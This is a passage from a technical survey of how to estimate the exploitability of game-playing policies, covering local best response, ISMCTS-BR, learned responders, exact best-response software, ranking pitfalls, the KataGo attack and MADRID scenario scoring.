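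Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) draw a stronger claim from a similar result in *OpenHoldem*. They trained a poker program by reinforcement learning, and LBR lost to it by more than 335 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. They accept that this does not prove the program flawless, but say it demonstrates that the program seeks to play a policy with low exploitability, and then explain what causes that low exploitability. LBR's loss does not support this claim, because it places no upper limit on what a better opponent could win.

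## Learning a best response with search and reinforcement learning

Local best response (LBR) looks one action ahead and values positions with a formula that suits only poker. *Approximate Exploitability*, by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, introduces ISMCTS-BR, which searches many moves ahead and values positions with a neural network trained on games against the target policy. The algorithm runs on chess and Go as well as poker, and the researchers checked it on policies whose exact exploitability they knew.

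### Why a fixed opponent makes the problem easier

Reinforcement learning works best when a given action in a given state always has the same chance of leading to each possible next state. This condition fails when two players learn at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment, and a move that used to win may lose once the opponent has changed. Fixing the target policy restores the condition, since the policy's moves become random events with constant probabilities, like the deal of the cards.

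In a game with hidden cards, the responder's state can include only what it has observed. Timbers and colleagues call this an *information state*: in poker, the responder's own cards, the public cards and all the betting so far. Each information state $s$ covers many full histories $h$, one for every hand the opponent might hold. If the responder takes action $a$ in $s$, its chance of arriving next at $s'$ against the target policy $\pi_T$ is

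$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{h \in s} \Pr(h \mid s)\; \Pr(s' \mid h, a, \pi_T)$$

Both factors depend on the rules and on $\pi_T$ but not on the responder's own policy, because its past moves are the same in every history in $s$ and their probabilities cancel. The responder therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem with its payoff at the end of the game, and a policy with the highest expected payoff is exactly a best response.

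Learning a best response to the rock-paper-scissors target from the earlier example involves only one decision. A learner that tries each action many times gets average scores close to −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors, so it chooses paper. In hold'em or Go, no learner can visit every information state, so a neural network has to generalise from the ones it has seen, and the result is only an approximate best response.

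Playing the target against a very strong general opponent can understate how exploitable the target is. An earlier draft of *Approximate Exploitability* describes a test in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The strong opponent was a nearly perfect equilibrium policy computed with the CFR+ algorithm, with an exploitability of about $10^{-5}$. Against a policy trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, it won only 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, another small game, the figure was 87%. An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent, but it does not adjust to a particular opponent's mistakes.

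### How ISMCTS-BR chooses a move

ISMCTS-BR is short for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many of them, running most of the simulations on moves that have done well so far. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, guides this search with a neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move (the *prior*) and predicts the result (the *value*). ISMCTS-BR follows the same design, except that one side always plays the fixed target policy.

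Before each of its moves, ISMCTS-BR runs a set number of simulations. Each one has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a hand for the opponent, using the exact probability of each hand given everything the opponent has done so far.
2. It plays forward from the current position. On the opponent's turns it takes an action from the target policy, as the target would play with the hand just drawn. At deals it draws cards at random. On its own turns it uses a selection rule called PUCB.
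3. When it reaches an information state that is not yet in the tree, it adds that state and asks the network for a value. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
4. It passes the result back up the path and updates the average result and visit count of every move along it.

In its usual form, PUCB picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

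where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, $P(s,a)$ is the network's prior, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the state and to the action, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Once the simulations are finished, the share of visits that each move received determines which move the responder plays.

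Earlier versions of this search for games with hidden information did not draw the opponent's hand from its exact probabilities. Timbers and colleagues note that such a search can beat simple opponents but does not converge to a best response, however long it runs. In the last-round poker example, strong and weak hands were equally likely at first, but after the opponent's bet the hand is strong with probability 0.75. Calling is worth 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5, so the responder should fold. A search that still drew strong and weak hands equally often would value the call at 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, and more simulations would only bring its estimate closer to that wrong value.

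LBR also uses the exact probabilities, but its formula ignores all later betting. ISMCTS-BR follows the target policy's real replies for several moves and then relies on a value learned from earlier games, so it can learn that checking now leads to a profitable all-in bet later.

### Training and its cost

The network learns from the responder's own games against the target. For each position in those games, training reduces the loss

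$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the final result of the game, $v$ is the value that the network predicted, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ lists the share of visits that the search gave each move, $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's prior and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The first term makes the value more accurate. The second moves the prior towards the search's choices, so that the next search starts from better guesses, and the third keeps the parameters small. In a game with hidden cards, the network sees only the information state, so its value is an average over the hands the opponent might hold.

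Each experiment in the published version used about 128 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play games and four more to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, an eighth as many steps as AlphaZero. The reported results are averages over the last five updates of the network, or roughly five million positions.

In a small game, an exact calculation takes far less time. According to the earlier draft of *Approximate Exploitability*, computing an exact best response to a stored policy in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds, while the learned method takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. The draft recommends exact exploitability wherever researchers can compute it. Even in much smaller games, measuring a policy can take longer than training it. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training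 took less than 4 hours per run, and calculating approximate exploitability took up to 12 hours.

The expense also limits how carefully researchers can tune the search. In the draft's experiments on games with hidden information, the number of simulations affected the results greatly and the network's architecture affected them little. For this reason, the group did no tuning for the runs against AlphaZero and, apart from fixing bugs, reported the first run in each setting. Those estimates are still valid lower bounds, but better settings might have raised them.

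### What the method needs from the target policy

ISMCTS-BR queries the target policy to work out the probabilities of the opponent's hands, which depend on how likely the target was to take each past action with each possible hand. It also queries the target for its replies in every simulation. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so only the replies are needed, and the method becomes standard Monte Carlo tree search against a fixed opponent.

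The list of hidden possibilities also has to fit in memory. This is easy in hold'em, where there are at most 1,326 possible pairs of cards a player can hold, but the requirement rules out games with very many hidden arrangements. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a learned model that generates plausible opponent actions might remove this limit, but leave that to future work.

The requirement for access to the target's probabilities is easier to relax. If the target is slow, researchers can train a network to imitate it and query the imitation inside the search. If the target returns only an action, they can estimate the probabilities by querying it repeatedly. The responder may then plan against a slightly inaccurate model of the target, but its winnings still come from games against the real target, so the lower bound holds, though it may be looser. The later preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*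 warns that such approximations can make a target policy look more robust than it is.

### Checks against known values

Timbers and colleagues first ran ISMCTS-BR against a policy that picks legal actions uniformly at random, and then against weak approximations of an equilibrium, which they made by stopping CFR+ after ten iterations. In Goofspiel, players bid for prizes with a fixed set of cards, and in Scotland Yard, a team of detectives hunts a fugitive across a map. The four small Scotland Yard maps were custom-made so that the group could compute exact values. The table shows the share of the exact best-response value that ISMCTS-BR achieved.

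| Game | Against random play | Against CFR+ after ten iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | n/a |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, "Glasses" map | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, "War Museum" map | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, "Queen Mary's Garden" map | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, "Kennington Double" map | 99% | 97.6% |
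| Limit hold'em | 90% | n/a |
| Connect 4 | 100% | n/a |
| Full Scotland Yard | 99% | n/a |
| Chess | 90% | n/a |
| Go | 100% | n/a |

Nobody can compute the exact value for full Scotland Yard, chess or Go, and the percentages for these games assume that a best response would beat random play every time. The draft attributes the shortfall in chess to draws, which made up about 10% of the games.

Random play is a poor stand-in for a strong program because almost any sensible opponent beats it. The CFR+ policies are a better test because they respond to the state of the game, but Timbers and colleagues chose ten iterations so that the policies would remain exploitable. They report that with more iterations, ISMCTS-BR still came close to the exact value, but small absolute errors became large percentages as exploitability approached zero. If a policy's true exploitability is 0.01 and the estimate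 is 0.005, the search has found only half of it. A high percentage against a weak policy therefore does not imply a high percentage against a strong one.

The group also tried the simple poker strategies that always fold, always call, always raise, or call and raise with equal probability.

| Game | Always fold | Always raise | Half call, half raise | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
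| Limit hold'em | 100% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| No-limit hold'em, four actions | 100% | at least 77% | at least 95% | 99% |

The no-limit version allows only fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. For the two "at least" figures, the group compared the winnings with 50 big blinds per hand, a ceiling on what a best response could win, so the true percentages may be higher. The weakest results are against the player who always raises, even though that player ignores its cards. In limit hold'em, the exact value against it is 3,698 mbb/h, and the missing 11% is about 400 mbb/h. That is more than the exploitability of six of the seven competition programs that Johanson and colleagues measured. Errors against a strong program may be smaller, but the estimate can fall hundreds of mbb/h short even against a policy this simple.

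Timbers and colleagues add that these simple strategies were particularly helpful during development, because the exact values let them check the algorithm in games of very different sizes. For always calling in limit hold'em, the estimate was 1.61 big blinds in the early draft, summed over the two seats, and 2.27 in the published version, while the exact value is 2.33. The policy was the same in both versions, so the whole increase came from a better search. Without the exact value, a reader of the draft could not have known that the estimate was almost a third too low.

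### Learned responders and local best response on the same policies

Timbers and colleagues ran LBR against some of the same policies. For limit hold'em, they report NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. All figures are in mbb/h.

| Target policy | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random action | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

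LBR does slightly better than the learned responder against the player who always calls, the one opponent for whom LBR's assumption about future play is exactly right. Against random play, LBR finds 65% of the exact value and the learned responder finds 90%. According to the earlier draft, LBR falls short because beating random play requires looking several steps ahead. Against the player who always folds, both methods find the full value, because the best response is to bet and one step of lookahead is enough to find it.

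In the no-limit game, the comparison uses the best LBR results from Lisý and Bowling's paper. These figures are in big blinds per hand.

| Target policy | ISMCTS-BR | Best LBR result | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 49.7 | 49.0 | about 50 |
| Half call, half raise | 47.9 | 24.4 | at most 50 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 1.259 | 4.020 | unknown |

The last row is the only one with a competitive program. Timbers and colleagues tested a reproduction of Slumbot 2016, built with data files and advice from its author, Eric Jackson. The reproduction lost 1,259 mbb/h to ISMCTS-BR, more than the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. The group stresses that ISMCTS-BR also won more than LBR, which won 522 and 763 mbb/h when it could act freely in every round. LBR won 4,020 only when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds. That restriction came from experience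 with poker, and ISMCTS-BR did not use it.

That comparison is fair to both methods, since a general algorithm should not have to depend on such tricks. However, the higher figure is the one to use for how exploitable Slumbot is. ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, the same four actions LBR used when it won 4,020. It could also have checked and called through two rounds and then bet as LBR did. A true best response with these four actions must therefore win at least about 4,020 from the original Slumbot. If the reproduction is faithful, ISMCTS-BR found less than a third of the weakness that LBR, a much simpler method, had already found.

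Li and colleagues include both kinds of responder in the evaluation protocol of their poker toolkit, *OpenHoldem*. Their learned version, DRL-BR, is simpler than ISMCTS-BR. It trains an agent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, treating the target as part of the environment, and then measures the agent's winnings in a long match with a correction for luck. Because DRL-BR doesn't search, it needs only the target's moves, while LBR and ISMCTS-BR also need the target's action probabilities for hands it does not hold. DRL-BR is therefore easier to use on a closed program, but it has to learn from experience what the target's bets reveal about its hand, which the other two methods calculate.

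The exploitability analysis of the toolkit's own reinforcement-learning program relies on LBR, which gave no bound above zero. The same program had beaten Slumbot by 111 mbb/h over 100,000 hands. A learned responder was the obvious next test, since LBR had underestimated the weakness of the random player by about a third and that of the half-raising player by about half. But the evidence from Slumbot suggests that a learned responder could also have fallen short, so a failure by DRL-BR would not have settled whether the program was exploitable.

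Researchers can also combine learned responders. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three separately and reports the highest of their results.

### Two AlphaZero variants in Go

Timbers and colleagues then turned to Go, where no exact value exists. They trained two AlphaZero-style agents that differed in how the network learned to predict results. AlphaZero MSE learned from the final outcome of each game. AlphaZero TD25 used a 25-step temporal-difference error, which compares each prediction with the network's own prediction 25 steps later. Both agents used 800 simulations per move when playing.

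If the responder's search had consulted the full agent, predicting each reply in each simulation would have required another 800 simulations. The group therefore used the agent's network without its search to predict replies inside the responder's search. The responder still played the actual games against the full agent.

| Measure | AlphaZero MSE | AlphaZero TD25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games won against the other agent | 23.25% | 76.75% |
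| Share of games ISMCTS-BR won against it | about 20% | about 40% |

AlphaZero MSE was the weaker player by about 207 Elo points, but ISMCTS-BR won only half as often against it as against the stronger agent. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the agent that lost the match was less exploitable, and that a developer who compared the agents only by match results could deploy the more vulnerable one. They acknowledge that match results may matter more where outsiders have too little access to an agent to probe it for flaws.

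That conclusion does not follow from the win rates of 20% and 40%. A win rate below 50% means that the responder lost on balance, and a copy of either agent would have won about half of its games against the original. AlphaZero TD25 already had a 76.75% win rate against AlphaZero MSE. Assuming that match used the same settings, the tightest lower bounds then available on a best response's win rate were 76.75% against AlphaZero MSE and about 50% against AlphaZero TD25, so AlphaZero MSE had the larger proven weakness. The experiment did show that a learner with this budget had more trouble with AlphaZero MSE.

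The group next trained the responder against an AlphaZero agent that used a single simulation per move. They then continued training the same network against the agent with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations. This *curriculum* of gradually stronger opponents raised the responder's win rate to around 90%. The agents had not changed, so the earlier estimates had been low because the search for a best response had failed. If the first runs underestimated the win rate by 50 percentage points or more, the 20-point difference between their results cannot show which agent is more exploitable.

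A curriculum probably helps because a new learner needs to win occasionally. If it loses every game, all moves look equally bad and it has nothing to learn from. It can quickly find a flaw in an agent that uses one simulation, and that flaw may persist in a modified form when the agent searches more.

The early draft of *Approximate Exploitability* describes a flaw that its responder found in an AlphaZero Go agent whose network, even without search, won every game against the Go programs Pachi and GNU Go. The responder kept playing instead of passing until the board was almost full. When both players finally passed, the responder won on score, although the agent's network had predicted a win for the agent until then. The researchers' best guess was that the agent had met positions like these only at the start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they were losing. Its network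 also gave passing a very low prior, so the search hardly examined what would happen after a pass until the end of the game.

Under human rules the players would have removed the responder's dead stones, and the agent would have won. Most computer Go environments skip that step. The exploit is legitimate under the rules the agent was trained on, and exploitability is always relative to such rules, but the exploit gives little evidence about whether the agent misjudges fights on the board. A win rate alone does not show whether the responder found a fault in scoring or in tactics, so the games are worth examining. Timbers and colleagues list as one benefit of a learned responder that it produces complete games, which show where the target goes wrong.

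### How hard a weakness is to find

Training a responder also produces a training curve, which plots its winnings against the target over time. The curve's final height is the lower bound on exploitability, and how quickly it rises measures how hard the weakness is to find.

Timbers and colleagues compare two policies in Leduc poker. One always folds and has an exact exploitability of 1, the chip that each player must put in at the start. The other is CFR+ stopped after seven iterations, with an exact exploitability of 1.01. A fully trained responder would therefore win about the same amount against either policy, but the training curves show that ISMCTS-BR had a harder time learning to exploit the CFR+ policy. Any bet wins against a player who always folds, so the responder can discover this in its first few hands. Against the CFR+ policy, it has to learn which hands to play and how in many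 different situations, each of which adds a little to its winnings.

This matters when an opponent has limited time or access. If two policies have the same worst case but one has a flaw that takes a hundred times as many games to find, that policy is safer against such an opponent. The Go agent in the early draft showed a similar pattern. The responder learned a highly effective exploit however many simulations the agent used, but it took significantly longer when the agent searched more.

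Difficulty measured this way depends on both the target and the learner. A learner with a different network, a curriculum or more simulations could find the same flaw much sooner, and a person might see it at once. The measure also fails when the curve stays flat, since a flat curve can come from a sound target or from a learner that never got started. In the draft's chess experiment, the responder could exploit an AlphaZero-style agent saved after 50,000 training batches but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. This is poor evidence that the agent had become sound, because it was still a weak player. With search, it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, and its network alone could not beat level 0. The group blamed a lack of signal, because the responder never found a first exploit and so never won a game to learn from. They proposed starting the responder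 from a network trained to predict the results of the agent's self-play games, rather than from random values.

Comparing versions of an agent from different stages of training requires similar care. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained responders against successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The responders' average reward per round fell from about 1.0 against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones, where a player who wins every round with a successful bid would average 2. The program may have become less exploitable, its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for these responders to find, or both. Separating these explanations would take a stronger search or a version of the game small enough for an exact calculation.

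## Comparing agents by how much a limited search can exploit them

A search that finds only part of each agent's weakness can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A's true exploitability is 0.5 and agent B's is 0.2. If the same search finds 30% of A's weakness and 90% of B's, the estimates are 0.15 for A and 0.18 for B. Both are valid lower bounds, but A looks safer even though it can lose two and a half times as much.

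### What would justify a ranking

Call the share of the true exploitability that a search finds its *recovery rate*, $r$. If $e$ is the true exploitability, the estimate is $\hat{e} = r e$. Agent A is then less exploitable than agent B exactly when

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} > \frac{\hat{e}_A}{\hat{e}_B}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and the right side is 0.15/0.18 = 0.83, so the ranking is wrong. If the recovery rates are equal, the left side is 1 and the agent with the lower estimate is less exploitable. If the estimates are far apart, the ranking can be correct even when the rates differ somewhat. With estimates of 0.02 and 0.20, the ranking is correct unless the recovery rate for the first agent is a tenth or less of the rate for the second.

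The same search with the same budget can find a larger share of one agent's weakness than of another's. In limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR recovered 100% of the exact value against a player who always folds and 89% against one who always raises. The comparison of the two AlphaZero variants in Go had the same problem, since nobody knew what share of either agent's weakness the search had found.

An exact exploitability value for one agent is sometimes enough to compare it with another. If B's exploitability is exactly 0.2, a search that wins 0.25 from A proves that A is more exploitable, even if the search missed some of A's weaknesses. The estimate of 0.15 in the example doesn't show which agent is more exploitable, because A's true value could be above or below 0.2.

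### Exact values for larger games

Most researchers who reported exact exploitability for learned agents did so in Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that computes it for five games with 6 million to 27 million information states. The games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces, each with two sets of rules.

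The software turns each player's policy into a list of numbers, one for every sequence of moves the player could make. With lists $x$ and $y$ and a payoff matrix $A$, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. The product $Ay$ gives what each of player 1's sequences earns against player 2's policy, and one pass backwards through the game picks the best move in every information state. The matrix is too large to store, so the software rebuilds parts of it as needed and splits the work according to the first two moves. A best response takes 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. *OpenSpiel* ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 GB.

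Many researchers thought that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly to raise its expected reward, would fail in self-play on games with hidden information. They reasoned that two learners can keep adapting to each other in cycles, and that low exploitability required algorithms built on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues used the software to test this belief by comparing four specialised algorithms (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD) with three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD). They ran each algorithm in each game with 50 settings and three random seeds, then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds so that any setting that had done well by luck would lose its advantage. The experiment took 7,000 training runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours.

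None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. ESCHER's designers had evaluated it on hidden tic-tac-toe, but only with approximate exploitability or head-to-head results. PSRO did poorly in most of the games. The researchers also tried training each of PSRO's best responses for up to 20 times as many games, but in the four board games about three quarters of those settings ended with an exploitability of 1, which means that an opponent playing a best response wins every game.

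Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons undervalued the generic methods because nobody had tuned them for this kind of game. These methods include a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random. The best weights for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Exact exploitability is also easier to tune against than head-to-head results because it gives one number to minimise.

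The group does not claim to have proved that generic methods are better. Four of the five games are similar, the agents trained for only 10 million steps, and the test included one version each of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of variants. The researchers who tuned the specialised algorithms also expected them to lose. They acknowledge this and published every run so that others could check the tuning.

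The experiment does not test learned estimates against exact values. The group reports learned estimates only to check its version of MMD against the original. It got approximate exploitabilities of 0.14 and 0.20 in two games where the original paper had 0.15 and 0.20. The agreement suggests that the two programs behave alike, but both searches could have underestimated the true value by the same share. The software makes the missing test easy to run, because a researcher can save a policy, train a responder against it, and compare the responder's winnings with an exact value that takes less than two minutes to compute.

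### What current protocols guard against

Exact calculation is still infeasible for most games of interest, so researchers have made their learned estimates more careful. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, train game-playing agents partly on games generated by a learned model. They report exact NashConv for three games, using Rudolph and colleagues' software for one of them, and estimate it for two larger games, Battleship on a 5×5 board and the card game Goofspiel with 13 cards.

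The agent is frozen, and ten PPO learners train against it from each seat. Each learner trains for 3,000 steps and then plays 100,000 evaluation games. The best of the ten scores is the estimate for that seat, and the estimates for the two seats are added to give NashConv. Using several learners protects against a single unlucky run. Taking the maximum of noisy scores inflates the result, but only slightly with 100,000 games per learner. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.003.

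Holeček and Lisý also report the average over the ten learners, which shows how much the result depends on finding a good learner. The table gives the best and average results for Goofspiel at the end of training, and its last column gives the average as a share of the best.

| Agent | Best of ten learners | Average of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 93% |
| MMD with the learned model | 0.763 | 0.708 | 93% |
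| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 78% |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 87% |
| R-NaD with the learned model | 0.168 | 0.093 | 55% |

With the same search budget, an average learner finds 93% as much exploitability as the best one against MMD, but only 55% as much against R-NaD with the learned model. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the gap between the best and average learners is between 0.05 and 0.08 in every row, which is a larger share of the best learner's result when that result is small. The best learner probably misses some exploitability too, and it may miss a larger share against the agents that look safest.

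Even so, some of the Goofspiel ranking is hard to overturn. R-NaD with the learned model would be as exploitable as plain MMD only if the search had recovered less than a quarter as large a share of its exploitability (0.168/0.732 = 0.23). The corresponding ratio against plain R-NaD is 0.47. The margins in Battleship are smaller. MMD with the learned model scores 0.817 and plain MMD 1.022, so their order would reverse if the share recovered from the first were less than about four fifths of the share recovered from the second. The average results for these agents are 75% and 81% of the best results, which suggests a smaller difference in recovery than that, but only the exact values could confirm it. Ranking by the average learner instead of the best also swaps one neighbouring pair of agents at each of the three points in training that Holeček and Lisý report for Battleship, though the most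 robust agent stays the same.

The protocol also flags a search as failed if the responder earns less than a copy of the agent would have earned from the same seat. No result based on the best of ten learners was flagged. The only flagged average was for R-NaD with the learned model in Goofspiel, where the search fell short for two of the ten trained agents. This check would have caught LBR's losses to DeepStack, but it misses failed searches in which the responder earns at least as much as the copy, such as one that finds an exploitability of 0.01 when the true value is 0.5.

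Holeček and Lisý say that their estimates are comparable only at the same budget. They argue that 3,000 steps, a tenth of what the most-trained agents received, is enough because learning to beat a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much easier. A natural way to measure this would be to run the same ten learners in the three games with exact NashConv values and compare the results.

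*Mean-Field Diffuser*, which plans for populations of up to 10,000 agents, trains three kinds of learner to search for weaknesses, because ten copies of one learner can all miss a weakness that another kind would find. The three are REINFORCE and PPO, which are both policy-gradient methods, and a greedy learner that looks one step ahead. The greedy learner can do very well in one of the three test environments, where each agent makes a single choice between two options. Looking one step ahead is a much weaker search in another environment, a battle between two teams that lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the two policy-gradient methods may fail there for similar reasons. The paper calls the highest of the three results "a tight lower bound", but being the highest of three does not show that it is close to the true value.

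The scale can also make an estimate look better than it is. *Mean-Field Diffuser* divides exploitability by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It reports a result below 0.05 for the team battle, where $H$ is 100. But discounted rewards always add up to between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no change of policy can gain more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing this by the paper's scale gives $2/H$, or 0.02, so every possible agent would score below 0.05 in that environment by the paper's own definitions. The scale does not affect the order of the agents, since it divides all of them by the same number, but it makes the small values poor evidence that an agent is near equilibrium.

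*Beyond Reasoning* tests whether its results for Solly, a Liar's Poker agent, depend on the seat or on the size of the responder's network. The researchers trained a separate responder for each seat for one million steps, using DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. In the three-player game, one responder faced two copies of Solly. The reported score is an average over the last ten evaluations, so that one lucky evaluation does not decide the result. A responder with layers four times as wide did no better, and the researchers conclude that network size was not the limit. But both networks used the same learning method, so they could have missed the same weakness.

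In a three-player game, the result also depends on how many opponents the search controls. A single responder against two copies of Solly never tests what two opponents could do together. When Solly played against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy in one seat won 15 units per 100 rounds, while Solly lost 3 and the other copy lost 12. The researchers think the first copy could read the second's bids because both used the same strategy. Solly's small loss came from this kind of cooperation, which a search with one responder cannot discover.

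### Responders that learn from old or shared games

Training several new responders for every agent takes many games. Reusing recorded games can reduce the number of new games needed, but whether this is safe depends on the opponents in those recorded games.

Researchers can freely reuse games against a frozen target because the responder's environment stays the same throughout training. Solly's responders relied on this, each learning from random samples of its last 100,000 moves.

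A responder trained on games against a different agent, or an earlier version of the same one, can learn the wrong response. In the last-round poker example, the opponent bets three quarters of its strong hands and one quarter of its weak ones, so calling the bet loses 2.5 big blinds on average and the best response folds. Suppose the recorded games come from an older version that bet every hand, so that a bet gave no information and calling won 5 on average. A responder trained on these games would learn to call and would lose 2.5 on average against the current version, which makes the lower bound looser. Reporting the 5 from the recorded games as the responder's winnings would be worse, because no opponent can earn more than 0 in that spot against the current version, so 5 is not a lower bound.

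One remedy is to weight each recorded game by how much more or less likely the current target is than the old one to have played that way. The current version bets strong hands 0.75 times as often as the old one and weak hands 0.25 times as often. With these weights, strong hands again make up 75% of the betting hands, and calling is again worth −2.5. But the weights for individual moves multiply over a game. If the current target is twice as likely to make each of ten recorded moves, that game gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such games can dominate the training.

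Holeček and Lisý met this problem when they replayed old games to train their agents. The agents were learning to play well rather than to exploit a fixed target, but they needed the same correction for opponents that had changed. Holeček and Lisý capped the weights at 100 because training in Battleship became unstable without a limit. Replay helped in the smaller games, but in the two largest, estimated NashConv was higher with replay than without it (0.499 against 0.356 in Goofspiel, and 1.223 against 1.155 in Battleship).

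Weighting also cannot supply actions that nobody took. If no player in the recorded games ever chose paper, no weighting will reveal that paper beats the rock-paper-scissors target from the earlier example. *Mean-Field Diffuser* proves an upper bound on the exploitability of agents trained on recorded data that includes a term for how far the recorded play is from the target play. That term does not change with the number of agents, so a larger population does not make up for missing play.

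Another approach is to use the recorded games only to learn the rules of the game, then train each responder inside the learned model against the current target. The model must be trained on both players' actions. Holeček and Lisý tested this on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some payoffs are doubled. A model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. When a model was trained on only one player's actions, its error grew during training because it could not separate the rules from the opponent's changing behavior. A learned model can still be wrong, and Holeček and Lisý's model of Leduc poker at first failed to represent the deal of the private cards.

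Sharing a pool of games among several agents can also distort comparisons between them. The agent whose style of play fills most of the pool gets the best-trained responder, so it tends to look the most exploitable. However researchers correct for this, the final score should come from new games against the real target, so that it remains a valid lower bound on exploitability.

### The KataGo case

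KataGo's victories over other strong Go programs did not show how much a prepared opponent could win from it. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a copy of KataGo would average 0 against it, and this was the best lower bound until Wang and colleagues trained their adversarial program. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which raised the bound to at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

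Finding an attack on KataGo does not show that it is more exploitable than the programs it had beaten. A weaker program that nobody has attacked still has a lower bound on exploitability near zero, so it would look safer in a table of published bounds. Those bounds depend partly on how hard researchers have searched for attacks on each program. A fair comparison would need a similar search against each program and some evidence that the search works about equally well on all of them.

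### What a report of approximate exploitability should state

Readers need at least five pieces of information to interpret an estimate or to compare it with another one:

- The budget, meaning the number of training steps and games for each responder, and whether the responder's score was still rising when training stopped.
- What the responder had access to. It may see only the target's moves, or also the probabilities behind them, and it may learn from new games or from recorded ones.
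- The number of random seeds and of different learning algorithms, with both the best and the average result and a count of the searches that failed.
- The actions the responder could take and the seats it played, since LBR's winnings against Slumbot varied so widely with the actions and rounds allowed.
- The share of the exact value that the same search recovers from a policy whose exploitability is known.

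The recovery rate matters most for ranking agents, and its usefulness depends on the test policy. An agent trained by the same method as those being compared, in a game where exact calculation is possible, is a better test policy than random play. If the search recovers 90% of one such agent's exploitability and 40% of another's, a researcher should rank two similar agents in a larger game only if their estimates differ by more than that gap could explain.

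## Scoring scenarios by regret against a reference policy

Local best response, ISMCTS-BR and the learned responders all start from the normal beginning of a game and search for a stronger opponent. MADRID, a method by Samvelyan and colleagues, instead uses a fixed set of opponents, all nominally weaker than the target policy, and searches for starting positions from which those opponents do better against the target than the target would do against itself.

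### The game and the target

Their test case was Google Research Football, a 3D simulation with eleven players on each side. A policy controls each of a team's ten outfield players separately, and the game's software controls the goalkeepers. At every time step each player picks one of 19 actions, such as moving in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting. A full match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes.

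The target policy was TiZero, which Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. Training began with the ball and players close to the opponent's goal and moved through ten levels of difficulty. TiZero then played against a growing pool of earlier copies of itself, with extra games against those most likely to beat it.

TiZero was much stronger than earlier systems. It won 85% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%. On TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, it reached 45.2, while the next-best system had 37.2 and the game's built-in "hard" bot had 24.9. The pool behind these ratings consisted of rival systems and saved copies of TiZero, so the ratings measure strength only relative to that pool.

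### The score

For a scenario $\theta$, a target policy $\pi_T$ and a reference policy $\pi_R$, MADRID's score is

$$\text{score}(\theta) = V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

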